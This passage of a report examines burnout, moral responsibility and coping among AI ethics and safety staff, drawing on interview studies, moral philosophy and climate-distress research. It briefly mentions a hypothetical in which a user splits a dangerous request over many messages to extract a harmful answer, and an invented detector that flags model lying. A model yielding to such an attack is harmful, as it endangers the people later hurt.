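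One of Duran and colleagues' participants found a partial answer in reporting how far a measured harm had fallen over a long period. This works for harms that happen often enough to count, but it can also distort the work. Another participant's boss wanted to know how much carbon a research proposal would remove, which the participant called an impossible thing to ask.

A lack of visible results can wear down self-efficacy even in people who do the job well. An evaluator who never learns whether her reports made a difference has little reason to think the next one will.

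### No point at which the work is finished

Safety staff often can't celebrate a launch and move on as a product team can, because users are about to find whatever the staff missed and the next model is already in development.

Staff whose job covers the whole company always have another product to check. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study belonged to a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own. The team had to find other people's products to work on, and every team in the company was using AI. A manager elsewhere described a five-year plan to build tools while working on 20 priority products, so that the same work could eventually reach every product team. Chowdhury told MIT Technology Review that it almost felt as if you couldn't take a break.

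Raising the same concern repeatedly also tires people. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners and reviewed documents. Several of the practitioners described what they called "ethical fatigue", and one was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. The dissertation is about bias in AI and reports fatigue only as a supplementary finding. With nine participants, it describes the experience well but is poor evidence of how common it is.

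### Reorganisation

Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff who lacked formal power relied on personal relationships, and that frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. They conducted 25 interviews, most with current or former responsible-AI staff and four with people who worked in machine learning without that focus, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and online events.

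An employee spends months learning which engineer influences a team and which manager will listen to her, and she gets one change made through them. Then the company reorganizes, the manager moves to another division, and her agreement with him ends because it was never a rule. She has to start again with someone who doesn't know what she does. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and struggled to find out what earlier teams had tried.

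Some people lost their jobs in reorganisations. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several lost their own jobs before or after the interviews. Another participant was informally asked to volunteer to carry on some of the work of a senior employee who had been laid off.

Some product engineers also find reorganisations stressful, but when their manager leaves, the company still wants to ship their product. An ethics employee whose manager leaves may have lost the only person willing to delay that product.

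### The personal cost of objecting

Ali and colleagues argue that these conditions shift risk from the company onto individuals. The company rewards teams for launches and for figures such as revenue or monthly users, but has no comparable figure for ethics. If no rule requires a review, an ethics specialist has to choose whether to raise a problem. Raising it threatens the targets her colleagues' promotions depend on, and perhaps her own promotion. If she says nothing and the product does harm, people may ask why she missed it.

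Dave, one of the interviewees, left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He had realised that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to act as the whistleblower, with no protection. He thought people in his position often weren't senior enough to make such decisions, or even to deliver the bad news.

The risk is greater for some people. One of Duran and colleagues' participants made a case to an executive based on what customers wanted, but the executive kept treating it as an accusation of racism. Malone-Gawu's participants from under-represented groups reported extra strain when they had to speak for everyone who wasn't in the room, and one described becoming "the conscience in the room".

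Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may be missing the people who fear retaliation most. But people with a grievance may also have been more eager to talk.

### Does this apply to staff who work on catastrophic risk?

These studies are mostly about fairness, ethics and harm to users. Nobody seems to have published a similar interview study of people who work on catastrophic risk, such as the danger that an AI system could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. We can only infer how far the findings apply to them.

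Pressure from launch dates probably carries over almost unchanged, since staff at the UK AI Security Institute have also complained about it. Reorganisation and layoffs seem likely to matter too, because a new manager can cancel a research programme on any subject.

AI safety staff may have more status than responsible AI staff. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible AI, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a team working on it at their company. A team that tests for catastrophic risks at a company whose stated purpose includes safety should be harder to overlook. Its members may also be better paid and spend less time explaining why the subject matters, which would reduce the first two challenges Duran and colleagues describe. Pay and status are resources, so they might protect against detachment more than exhaustion. But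 they don't give staff authority, and staff who have them have more to lose by objecting.

Feedback is likely to be worse for work meant to prevent a rare disaster. An engineer who cuts a system's error rate for one group of users from 10% to 6% can rerun the test the next morning and see the change. Suppose another team's work, if effective, cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without one is then about 95%, compared with about 90% if the work has no effect. Someone who began by thinking the work equally likely to be effective or useless should, after five years without a disaster, raise her estimate that it is effective only from 50% to about 51%.

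The evaluator can at least check whether a fix stops the attack she found, so her troubles are probably closer to those of responsible-AI staff. An alignment researcher whose method is meant for systems that don't exist yet may get no such test for years. For researchers in that position, invisible success may be a bigger problem than the interviews suggest.

### Signs a manager can look for

These signs come from the interviews and the reasoning above. Nobody has tested them as a screening tool, so each is a reason to ask a question rather than a diagnosis.

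| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Answerable without authority | People ask her to explain a problem after launch, but she can't say who had the power to delay it |
| Unrecognised persuasion | She spends much of her week winning colleagues over, and none of it appears in her goals or her review |
| Invisible success | She can list the tests she ran this year but not one decision that changed because of them |
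| No finishing point | Neither she nor her manager can say what would count as enough work for this quarter |
| Reorganisation | She keeps explaining the same finding to new people, and earlier agreements have lapsed |
| Personal cost of objecting | She is blunt in private and mild in writing, or asks a colleague to raise the point for her |

The last sign, a quiet meeting, is the easiest to misread. It may mean that everyone is satisfied with the release, or that the last person who objected is no longer on the team. The manager can compare what people say in the meeting with what they tell her privately. If they are afraid of her, she won't hear a difference, and someone outside the team will have to ask.

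## Working out what one person is responsible for

An evaluator who feels responsible for a release she could not stop may be partly right. Suppose that six months after the launch, a user spreads a dangerous request over a dozen messages, as she did in her tests, and uses the answer to hurt people. She knew about the weakness. The executive kept the launch date anyway, the monitoring team missed the conversation, and the user did the harm. A rival's model might have given the same answer. How much of the responsibility for the harm is hers?

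### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole group, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by two tests.

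Thompson (2017) explains the tests in more detail in *Designing Responsibility*. The causal test is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act or omission. The volitional test is whether the person could have done otherwise. Ignorance or compulsion can make doing otherwise harder or impossible.

The executive meets both tests. He read the report, so he can't plead ignorance. He may say he had no choice because a rival was about to release, but Thompson takes such claims to mean only that an official did not choose which options he had. The executive still picked one of them, and he could have ordered much stricter monitoring too.

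The evaluator's accurate report did not cause the harm. If she had softened it, and a blunter version would have changed the decision, she would meet both tests too. The case is harder if she reported honestly but never took the matter above the executive. She would then bear some responsibility if going higher was a realistic option and would probably have worked.

The rival's model makes the causal test harder to apply. If the user could have got the same answer from it, the harm might have happened without this release. Thompson calls the plea "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" the excuse from alternative cause. If it excuses one company, it also excuses the other, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would have depended on it had the other sufficient cause been absent.

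Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Nobody can say who is responsible for "harm from AI", but it is fairly easy to say who decided to release this model on Thursday with a known weakness. Even then, the harm can be far greater than all the individual faults put together. Thompson accepts this, and would make particular people answerable for finding and fixing the flaws in how the organisation works. Part of the responsibility the evaluator feels may therefore not belong to anyone, and she needn't take it on just because nobody else has.

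### "It makes no difference what I do"

Some people conclude from the number of hands that they owe nothing. Their argument has two premises:

1. I have a duty to act for the sake of an outcome only if my act would change that outcome.
2. Thousands of people affect how AI turns out, and it will turn out the same whether or not I do my part.

If both are true, the evaluator has no duty to run another test for the sake of preventing a catastrophe.

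The expected-value reply is to reject the second premise. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should not ignore a tiny chance of affecting a very large number of people. Kagan developed the idea in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) with an example about buying chicken. A butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, so one purchase in 25 triggers an order and the rest change nothing. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

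More generally, suppose that n acts together do harm B and bring benefit g, and that each act is equally likely to be the trigger. Each act then has an expected harm of B/n and an expected benefit of g/n. If B is larger than g, each act does more harm than good in expectation.

Safety findings could work the same way. If executives delay a launch once ten serious findings have come in, and nobody knows the running count, one more finding has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the delay. But that figure applies only when the count is unknown. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that stays green until 24 chickens have sold, so a customer who sees green knows that her purchase won't matter. An evaluator is in the same position if she knows that hers is only the second finding and the launch is tomorrow.

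Kagan's reply also depends on a trigger, a threshold at which one more person's action makes the harm worse. He describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person and each adding too little current for the victim to feel. The switches together cause agony, though no single one seems to make the pain worse. Kagan nevertheless argues that every case of collective harm has such a threshold.

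The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, disagrees with Kagan. She argues that one act sometimes has no chance of making a difference, and sometimes has a chance so small that it is effectively zero. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks she exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion is false. Nefsky's point about very small chances matters a good deal to safety staff, though the dispute over imperceptible pain probably matters little to them, since people would notice a catastrophe.

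### The 82,000 lives

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people working on AI safety together lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone from 10% to 9%. The risk falls by 1 in 100, or an average of 1 in 100,000 per worker. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is 82,000 expected lives saved per worker.

A conscientious person can do herself serious harm by reasoning from this number. If the reduction takes ten years at 2,000 hours a year, each hour of work seems to save about four lives. Going home an hour early for dinner with friends then looks like letting four people die, which no dinner could justify. This reasoning also gives her no point at which to stop working, because the next hour always seems to save another four lives.

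Her control, meanwhile, is tiny. If she left and her contribution were lost, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 9% to 9.001%. She could never observe that change, because history happens only once and the catastrophe will either occur or not. She would feel responsible for 82,000 lives without being able to tell whether she had saved any of them.

The mistake is to treat an average share as the effect of one person. Her marginal effect is the difference between what happens with her and what happens without her, and it depends on how people's work combines:

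| How the work combines | Effect of losing one person | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds the same amount | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| Returns diminish, so that four times the staff would only double the reduction | 1 in 200,000 | 41,000 |
| 900 people would have achieved just as much | None | 0 |
| The effort fails unless all 1,000 take part | 1 in 100 | 82 million |

The average share is 82,000 in every row. In the last row, each person's marginal effect is 82 million, and adding up all 1,000 of them gives 82 billion, ten times the world's population. Marginal effects need not add up to the total, because they aren't shares of it.

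Kagan rejects counting shares for a similar reason, using an example from Parfit. Five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Dividing the total equally gives each person credit for five lives, so the fifth person would seem justified in staying with the group, even though her staying saves nobody and she could go elsewhere to save one person who will otherwise die.

If the evaluator's company would replace her with someone nine-tenths as effective, the expected number of deaths from her leaving falls from 82,000 to 8,200 in the first row.

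None of this shows that 82,000 is too high. If she has no idea where the thresholds are, Kagan's method can still give her the average as a best guess. But people usually know something about their own position, such as whether two colleagues are running the same tests. They also know that the seventieth hour of a week is worth less than the tenth, and that it may do net harm if a tired evaluator marks a dangerous answer as safe.

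### Doing enough

Even with a correct marginal figure, it is hard to tell from an expected-value rule when someone may stop. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, shows this with two drivers. Ms. Lavish takes her SUV out for fun most Sundays and lives extravagantly in every other way. Ms. Green has a tiny apartment, hardly ever drives, and occasionally takes an old car to the woods for a hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and pleasure, the rule must forbid both or neither. Forbidding neither lets Lavish do as she likes, while forbidding both denies Green a rare outing that will almost certainly harm nobody.

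Safety staff face the same problem with time off. One evaluator skips half her tests every week, while another does all of hers and takes Saturday off. If an afternoon of skipped tests reduces expected safety as much as a free Saturday does, the rule must treat them alike, which seems wrong.

Nefsky proposes what she calls an imperfect obligation, a duty to do enough over time rather than at every opportunity. The careless evaluator fails in that duty through the pattern of her work, while the careful one can rest without failing in it. Someone who accepts expected value as a complete theory of ethics may reply that taking the Saturday off is wrong, and Nefsky concedes that her argument won't persuade them. But the argument should worry anyone who uses the 82,000 figure without holding that theory.

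Nefsky also rejects the first premise of the no-difference argument. In her view, an act can make real progress towards an outcome without deciding it. She gives the example of a person who votes because it does something towards electing a candidate, without imagining that one ballot will decide the result. Fanciullo disputes this solution in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, and it is hard to say what progress amounts to if the outcome would have been the same. But Nefsky's argument for doing "enough" can stand without this solution, because it needs only small chances.

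"Enough" is vague, and Nefsky leaves it to a fuller theory to settle the amount. A job partly settles it, since an employee has agreed to hours and tasks. The duty is also stricter when a person has only one chance to act or when their act is likely to matter. The evaluator may skip some optional weekend testing, but she must report the attack because nobody else has found it and the launch is on Thursday.

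### When others don't do their share

Several philosophers have proposed limits on what one person owes. Each has to answer the complaint that many others, including the leaders of rival companies, are doing less than they should.

Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) argues that the duty to help others does not require more of a person than it would if everyone did their part. Suppose that making AI safe takes 400,000 hours of work a week and that 10,000 people ought to share it, at 40 hours each, but only 1,000 do. If those 1,000 had to do all the work, each would owe 400 hours a week, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Under Murphy's principle, each of them still owes 40 hours.

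One objection to a fair-share limit is that people remain at risk even when the shortfall is someone else's fault. Nefsky reports Robert Noggle's version, that such a limit would let someone who has done her share walk past a person drowning in a pond. Nefsky answers that the objection is much weaker if the limit covers only contributions that are very unlikely to make a difference by themselves. This seems right for safety staff. Having done her fair share can excuse the evaluator from a fifth weekend of routine testing, but not from reporting a fault that only she has found.

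It is also unclear what everyone doing their part would look like. If "everyone" includes rival companies and governments, they might agree to wait two weeks, and nobody would have to work the weekend. If it means only her own team, her share could be exhausting. Murphy's limit also applies only to the duty to help, not to the duty to avoid doing harm, so a company that creates a danger can't excuse itself by saying it has done its fair share.

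In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams rejected the idea that we are just as responsible for harm we fail to prevent as for harm we do. If that idea were right, what I have to do could depend at any moment on other people's bad conduct, and the commitments my life is built around would be just one more thing to weigh. Williams thought this was an attack on a person's integrity. A staff member who points out that rivals are reckless doesn't answer him, because he objected to letting their conduct determine how she lives.

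Williams's argument from integrity doesn't always justify taking time off, though. In one of his examples, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought that Jim probably should. He objected that utilitarians find this answer too obvious. For many safety staff, the work is itself one of the commitments their lives are built around, so integrity may give them reason to work more as well as less.

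In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young distinguished two kinds of responsibility. One is blame for a past harm, which falls on the people who did wrong. But some harms result from many people acting within accepted rules. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no particular landlord or official has mistreated her. Young held that everyone whose actions contribute to the social structure behind such a harm shares a responsibility to change it. This second kind of responsibility concerns the future and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends partly on their power and on how much they benefit from the structure.

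On this view, when others fail to act, the evaluator has a reason to persuade and organise them, not to do their work for them. An executive or a founder has more power and gains more from the race, so they bear more responsibility. Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to the book, that people who keep neglecting a forward-looking duty eventually deserve blame. Her objection is a good one, and it applies to a company that has had five launches to fix its release process.

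Young's account seems to fit structural risk best. Murphy's is probably more useful to someone tired at the end of the work week, because it limits how much they are responsible for doing.

### Complicity

Because she works for a developer, the evaluator can also be accused of helping to create the danger. Her tests are a step towards releasing a model. Customers may trust the model more because her team examined it, and the company can mention her team when a government asks about safety.

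Christopher Kutz gave an influential account of this kind of charge in *Complicity* (2000). In Nefsky's summary (*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, 2023), a person takes part in a collective action if she acts with a "participatory intention", meaning that she intends to do her part in a joint project. The result is then partly hers, and she can say "We did it", even if her own part changed nothing. One of Kutz's examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, where no single crew made much difference to the destruction.

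The evaluator's responsibility therefore depends on which project she intends to join. If her job is to help the company release models safely, and she does it willingly, then on Kutz's account she takes part in releasing them. This seems to hold even if she says she only wants to find faults and would be delighted if the launch fell through, since an airman who hated the war still meant to fly the mission.

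The best reply is that taking part in something isn't automatically wrong. Someone first has to show that the company's development of AI is wrong, and thoughtful people disagree about that. Even if it is, taking part could still be justified. Nefsky points out that a plausible complicity view has to allow exceptions when there is a strong enough reason to take part, or it would forbid driving a dying person to hospital because of the emissions. Making a dangerous model less dangerous could be such a reason.

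But then the work has to do some good. Nefsky discusses a case of Parfit's in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. She argues that if pouring in a pint is merely a way to express concern, holding up a supportive banner would do just as well. A safety team whose reports never change a decision is close to merely expressing concern. It can't defend its part in the releases by pointing to safety, although its members may have good reason to expect that the next report will change a decision.

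### Someone less careful would take the job

Many safety staff would answer the charge by saying that if they left, a less careful person would replace them. Williams also describes a case like this. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons research, is offered a job doing it. If he refuses, someone with fewer scruples will take the job. Many people feel that George still has a strong moral reason to refuse.

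Nefsky uses the case to separate two easily confused problems. In Williams's story the harm will happen whatever George does, so the question is why he should avoid taking part in it. When the outcome is still open, we can also ask what a person's choice might prevent. She thinks there should be more or stronger reasons to act in open cases. Most safety jobs are open cases, or at least nobody has shown that they aren't.

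Suppose the evaluator catches eight out of ten serious faults a year, and her likely replacement would catch six. By the argument from replacement, her staying prevents two faults a year from slipping through. That may be well worth a career, but it is much less than the eight she would name if asked what she had achieved.

The best reply to the argument that a worse person would replace her is that anyone can use it. Thompson's objection to the excuse from alternative cause applies here, because if a worse replacement cleared one employee of blame, it would clear everyone who works there. The argument can give her a reason to take the job, but it can't excuse what she does in it. It is also a convenient belief for someone with a good salary, and she usually can't check it. Since AI safety appears to have more trainees than permanent posts, her replacement might be just as careful as she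 is. That would weaken her case for staying, but it should also make her less afraid that leaving would be a disaster.

The argument also holds only while she is more careful than whoever would replace her. It fails if she starts softening reports to keep her position.

Some people state such conditions in advance. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to work at Anthropic on the character of its Claude models, and published his views on safety-focused people joining such companies. According to an automatic summary of the post, he pledged to leave if his impact, his freedom to speak or his assessment of the risk warranted it. Others can hold him to a public pledge, though it doesn't settle whether he was right to join.

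Someone who works on safety at an AI developer therefore probably does participate in what the developer does. Whether she is wrong to take part depends on what the company is doing and whether her work makes it less dangerous. Her good intentions don't settle either question, and neither does the fact that a worse candidate could fill her job. Whether she should resign also depends on what else she could do.

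### Four questions to answer in writing

A member of staff can turn most of this into a page about her own job. Writing it down helps because "I am responsible for safety" sounds reasonable until she has to say which decisions it covers. In the week before the launch, the evaluator might write:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What do I control? | Which attacks I try, what my report says, and whether I sign it. |
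| What can I influence? | The release date. I can recommend a delay and ask the executive's manager to look at the finding, but I can't decide. |
| What did I promise? | To report every serious weakness before launch and to retest any fix within a week. I did not promise that the model would be safe. |
| What am I contributing to? | A release that I think is two weeks early, and a company that may win customers because of my team's name. Also fewer dangerous answers than there would be without my tests. |

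She is fully responsible for the first row and for keeping the promises in the third. She is responsible for making a serious attempt at the second, and the executive is responsible for the decision. People tend to leave the last row blank or fill it with excuses, so it is worth showing to a friend outside the company. If she can't name anything her work has changed in a year, she should write that down too.

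Honest answers may not stop her feeling guilty, but she can check the feeling against them. Her manager should also read the first three rows. If he thinks she can hold up a release and she thinks she can't, they should find that out before Thursday.

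## What an individual can do to keep working

The evaluator can decide in writing what she is responsible for and still lie awake worrying about everything else. Some habits and ways of thinking may help her with that worry. They won't change the release date or slow a rival, so they are a poor substitute for the authority she lacks, but she has to keep working without it.

### Coping with the problem, the feeling or the meaning

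The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman distinguished coping that tries to change the source of stress from coping that tries to change the feeling it causes. Folkman later added a third kind, meaning-focused coping, which suits prolonged stress. According to *Identifying Types of Eco-Anxiety, Eco-Guilt, Eco-Grief, and Eco-Coping in a Climate-Sensitive Population*, people who cope this way rely on their beliefs, values and goals to keep going.

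The evaluator copes with the problem by running another test, and with the feeling by going swimming or telling herself that the weakness probably isn't serious. She copes through meaning by reminding herself that careful testing is worth doing even in a week when it changes nothing.

Some of the most relevant research is about young people's worry over climate change. *How do children cope with global climate change?* (Ojala, 2012) surveyed 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds, and *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) surveyed 321 teenagers. Teenagers who used more problem-focused or meaning-focused coping tended to believe more strongly that they could help the environment, and to do more for it. Those who played down the threat tended to believe this less strongly and to do less.

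Young people who concentrated on the problem of climate change tended to feel worse, but this link was weaker among those who also used meaning-focused coping (Ojala, 2025, "Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change," *Psychology and Climate*).

A Finnish doctoral thesis followed adolescents for up to three years, with between 650 and 3,000 participants in each part of the research. It concluded that environmental behaviour alone can increase distress, because no single person can solve climate change (University of Helsinki, *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*). These findings are correlations, and the most worried teenagers may simply do the most. The thesis recommends building up adolescents' trust in what communities can do.

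If safety staff are similar, an evaluator who answers every worry with another test may do more good and feel worse. The effect could be milder for her, since she has much more influence over one company's model than a teenager has over the climate.

### What climate scientists report

Climate scientists are closer to safety staff in age and training. Calabria and Marks (2024), in *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, collected about 20 publications on how climate scientists feel. The review did not grade the studies' quality, and it includes personal essays and commentaries alongside surveys.

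One of the surveys went to 233 scientists who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 92 replied. Of those, 61% had felt anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% felt it frequently. The rate among all 233 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the others felt this way, to 85%, if all of them did.

Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues surveyed 249 researchers in Chile for *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (2025). About 47% felt distressed about climate change frequently or every day, but only 3.6% said their concerns almost always or always interfered with their work or study, and half never had trouble sleeping because of it. So people can be distressed often and still function, which is roughly what Greenberg also found among people working on large global problems.

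Older researchers in Chile were less anxious (the correlation between age and anxiety was −0.36). They may have learned to cope, or the most distressed of their generation may have left the field, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Calabria and Marks describe an interview study of 13 climate scientists, some of whom coped by keeping their working selves apart from their private selves. One doubted they would be "in very good shape" if they thought about the subject all the time. Others relied on graveyard humour. Calabria and Marks suspect that the effort of pushing feelings away may wear people down, but nobody has studied the consequences closely in this group.

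Much of this probably applies to AI safety staff, who have also studied the thing they fear and also depend on governments and companies to act. However, a climate scientist mostly measures a danger that other people cause, while the evaluator's own employer builds the models she worries about. Keeping work mentally separate from the rest of life, which may let a climate scientist sleep, may also let an evaluator avoid asking whether she should have signed the report. Climate scientists also largely agree on the main facts, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about how great the danger is, so safety staff can't rely on a consensus in the same way.

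### When the fear survives the evidence

Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, often includes an exercise where patients weigh the evidence for a worrying thought. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg gave the example of someone who is worried because a friend hasn't answered a text. The patient identifies the thought behind the worry ("maybe my friend doesn't like me anymore"), lists the evidence for and against it, and often feels better because the thought turns out to be exaggerated.

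Listing the evidence for a fear works by correcting a mistaken belief. Someone who has spent three years reading about AI risk has already listed the evidence, and may reach the same conclusion if she does it again. Calabria and Marks make the same point about climate change, where frightening beliefs are often accurate. A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described an anxious client whose previous therapist treated her fear as irrational. She became more anxious and felt that even her therapist didn't understand her.

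It would be a mistake to give up on the exercise altogether. *Higher levels of eco-distress in psychotherapy out-patients with depressive and anxious symptoms* found that unhelpful ways of handling emotion contributed to patients' distress about the environment, and recommends that therapists work on them. A fear can be realistic while the beliefs around it are badly wrong:

| Thought | Is weighing the evidence likely to help? |
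|---|---|
| "AI could cause a catastrophe" | Not much, if she has already studied the question carefully |
| "We are certainly doomed" | Yes. Greenberg's answer is that anyone who is certain is overconfident |
| "If I take Saturday off, people will die" | Yes. She can work out what one Saturday of her work changes |
| "Nobody else here is worried" | Yes. She can ask two colleagues |

For the first thought, Greenberg suggests a question from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise cognitive therapy: if a dial set how much fear you feel, where would you put it? Rodriguez, who had been defending her fear as proportionate to the danger, said at once that she would turn it far down, though not to zero. The question lets people consider whether that much fear is useful without first settling whether it is justified.

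### Accepting that it could happen

Acceptance means no longer fighting the fact that something terrible is possible, while still working to prevent it. Greenberg compares someone who does this to a patient who will probably die within a year but has a small chance of surviving. The patient can admit that death is likely and still take every treatment. A patient in denial may skip treatment and may have to keep pushing away the thought of dying.

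On the night before the launch, the evaluator might apply this as follows:

1. She puts the fear into a plain sentence, such as "This model could help someone hurt people, and I can't stop the release."
2. She notices what her mind does next. It will probably replay the meeting with the executive and give her better lines.
3. She lets the sentence stand without arguing with it or looking for reassurance, and expects the fear to rise and fall.
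4. She asks if there is anything useful left to do tonight. If there is, she does it. If there isn't, she goes back to her evening, and repeats the steps when the thought returns.

Greenberg offered acceptance as advice and supported it with analogies, so his interview is weak evidence that it works for safety staff.

It is also easy to confuse with giving up. Some of the 16 climate scientists in another interview study thought humanity had lost the battle to stop climate change, and this seemed to bring them a kind of inner peace. The study raises the question of whether this was acceptance or resignation. For the evaluator, the fourth step distinguishes the two, because someone who has resigned herself no longer asks what is left to do.

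A person who has lost hope may need to start with the fourth step. Greenberg describes behavioural activation, which he calls one of the most effective treatments for depression. Depressed people stop doing things they used to enjoy, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. In the treatment, they list these activities, predict how much they will enjoy each one, do it whatever they predicted, and then rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted, and they can start without first deciding whether life has meaning.

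### Limiting the news

Safety staff can't ignore AI news, because some of it affects their work. But Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of stressful articles only remind readers of a danger they already knew about.

He also explains why constant checking doesn't harden people to bad news. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Before each trip, the friend studies the weather reports and cancels if the forecast is poor. From each safe flight, he learns that flying is safe if he checks obsessively, so the fear never fades. Someone who refreshes a news feed all evening may be learning a similar lesson.

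Greenberg himself subscribes to a service that sends one story a day. The evaluator needs more than that, but she could adapt the idea:

- She lists the kinds of news that would change what she does this week, such as a newly published attack on models like hers.
- She picks two or three sources that reliably carry such news and reads them at a fixed time.
- She agrees with a colleague that whoever hears of something urgent will phone the other.

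The phone call matters because people find it easier to stop watching when they trust that somebody will tell them.

A staff member can test whether the limit helps. People tend to try a new habit in their worst week, and the next week is usually better whatever they do. So she could toss a coin every Sunday for eight weeks to decide whether the limit applies that week, and write down each morning how she slept. Eight weeks is only long enough to detect a large difference, but a small one probably isn't worth the trouble.

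### Rest that works as rest

People who scroll through social media to unwind often end up more tense than when they started. Greenberg suggests replacing such habits with activities that meet the same need and that people feel glad about afterwards, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend. The usual mistake is to replace scrolling with something useful, such as reading a technical paper, which doesn't meet the need for rest.

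Scheduling rest before the week starts helps. An evaluator who decides at six each evening whether she has done enough has to overcome her guilt about stopping each time, when she is most tired. Deciding in advance to stop at six, except in launch week, means she only has to do this once. People in Greenberg's survey also advised newcomers to act on early signs like bad sleep or fading motivation, and to keep some friends outside the field.

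*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a personal essay, disagrees with part of this. It attributes most burnout in the field to lost hope and says overwork usually isn't the cause, so people who take a few months off often come back with the same problem. It suggests two ways to check whether despair comes from beliefs about AI. Someone who feels hopeless about most things, including plans unrelated to AI, is probably depressed, and the despair about AI is a symptom. If someone thought the odds were just as bad two years ago but felt fine, something other than their view of the odds has changed.

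The checks are sensible. The essay's claim that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to fix hopelessness is too strong, because it relies on the author's acquaintances. In Greenberg's survey, therapy, medication and talking to friends or family were most often named as most helpful by people who had tried them. That is only self-report too, but the essay is not a good reason for anyone to stop taking medication.

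### Goals that can be finished

A goal such as "prevent a catastrophe" doesn't give a researcher anything to finish by the end of the week. Howie Lempel, a former chief executive of 80,000 Hours, described the effect in its *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025). He used to lose the hour before each weekly meeting with his boss to anxiety, wondering how to get three more projects done before it started.

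In an invented example, a researcher is building a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying. In the first week, her goal is to help prevent a catastrophe. A month later, she sets herself two tasks on Monday morning and keeps to them.

| | First week | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help prevent a catastrophe | Test the detector on 200 conversations by Wednesday, and write up the result by Friday whatever it is |
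| Monday | A rival announces a model. She drops her experiment and reads reactions until seven | A rival announces a model. She reads one summary at four and carries on |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | She decides that her project is too small and sketches a bigger one | The detector catches 54 of 60 lies, but also flags 28 of 140 honest conversations |
| Thursday | She works until eleven to catch up | She writes two pages and leaves at six |
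| Friday | She tells her manager she should have done more | Her team decides not to use the detector yet |
| Hours | 58 | 42 |

The second week's result is disappointing because the detector raises a false alarm in 20% of honest conversations. If one real conversation in a thousand contained a lie, only about one alarm in 220 would be correct. But she has a finished result, and it stops her colleagues from relying on a tool that doesn't work. She can know on Friday that her work was useful, even though she may never know if she has helped to prevent a catastrophe.

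A researcher who sets small goals can finish something every week for a year and contribute nothing, and easy tasks are the most tempting to choose. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* advises people to pick work they enjoy, which could make this problem worse. The researcher still needs the large goal when she chooses a project, so she should ask once a quarter whether her current project is the best use of her time, and she can leave the question alone until the next quarter.

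Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist interviewed in the same 80,000 Hours collection, used to tell depressed patients never to give up on their goals. He later began asking how much more effort they wanted to put in and what else they might do. He admits that people who achieve great things often fail repeatedly first, so he has no rule for when to stop.

### Essays from inside the field

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, wrote a series of essays called *Replacing Guilt*. In *Half-assing it with everything you've got*, he explains that he had noticed guilt and shame making many of his friends less productive and draining their motivation. These are one person's observations of people he knew.

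The title of that essay refers to a way of limiting effort. Akash's *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post* interprets it as trying as hard as possible to reach a result that is merely good enough. The evaluator might decide that an internal note needs to be clear and correct but not elegant, and put all her skill into meeting that standard quickly.

Soares also has a method for vague guilt, recorded in Andy Matuschak's notes on the series, in which the person looks for the specific thing she should have done instead. "I should have done more this week" might become "I should have started the multi-message tests on Tuesday, when I was reformatting a chart." She can then choose differently next time. If she can't name anything, she has nothing to learn from the guilt.

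Soares ends by arguing that only what actually happens will count. Since guilt can't alter the past, all anyone can do is take the available action that seems most likely to lead to a good future.

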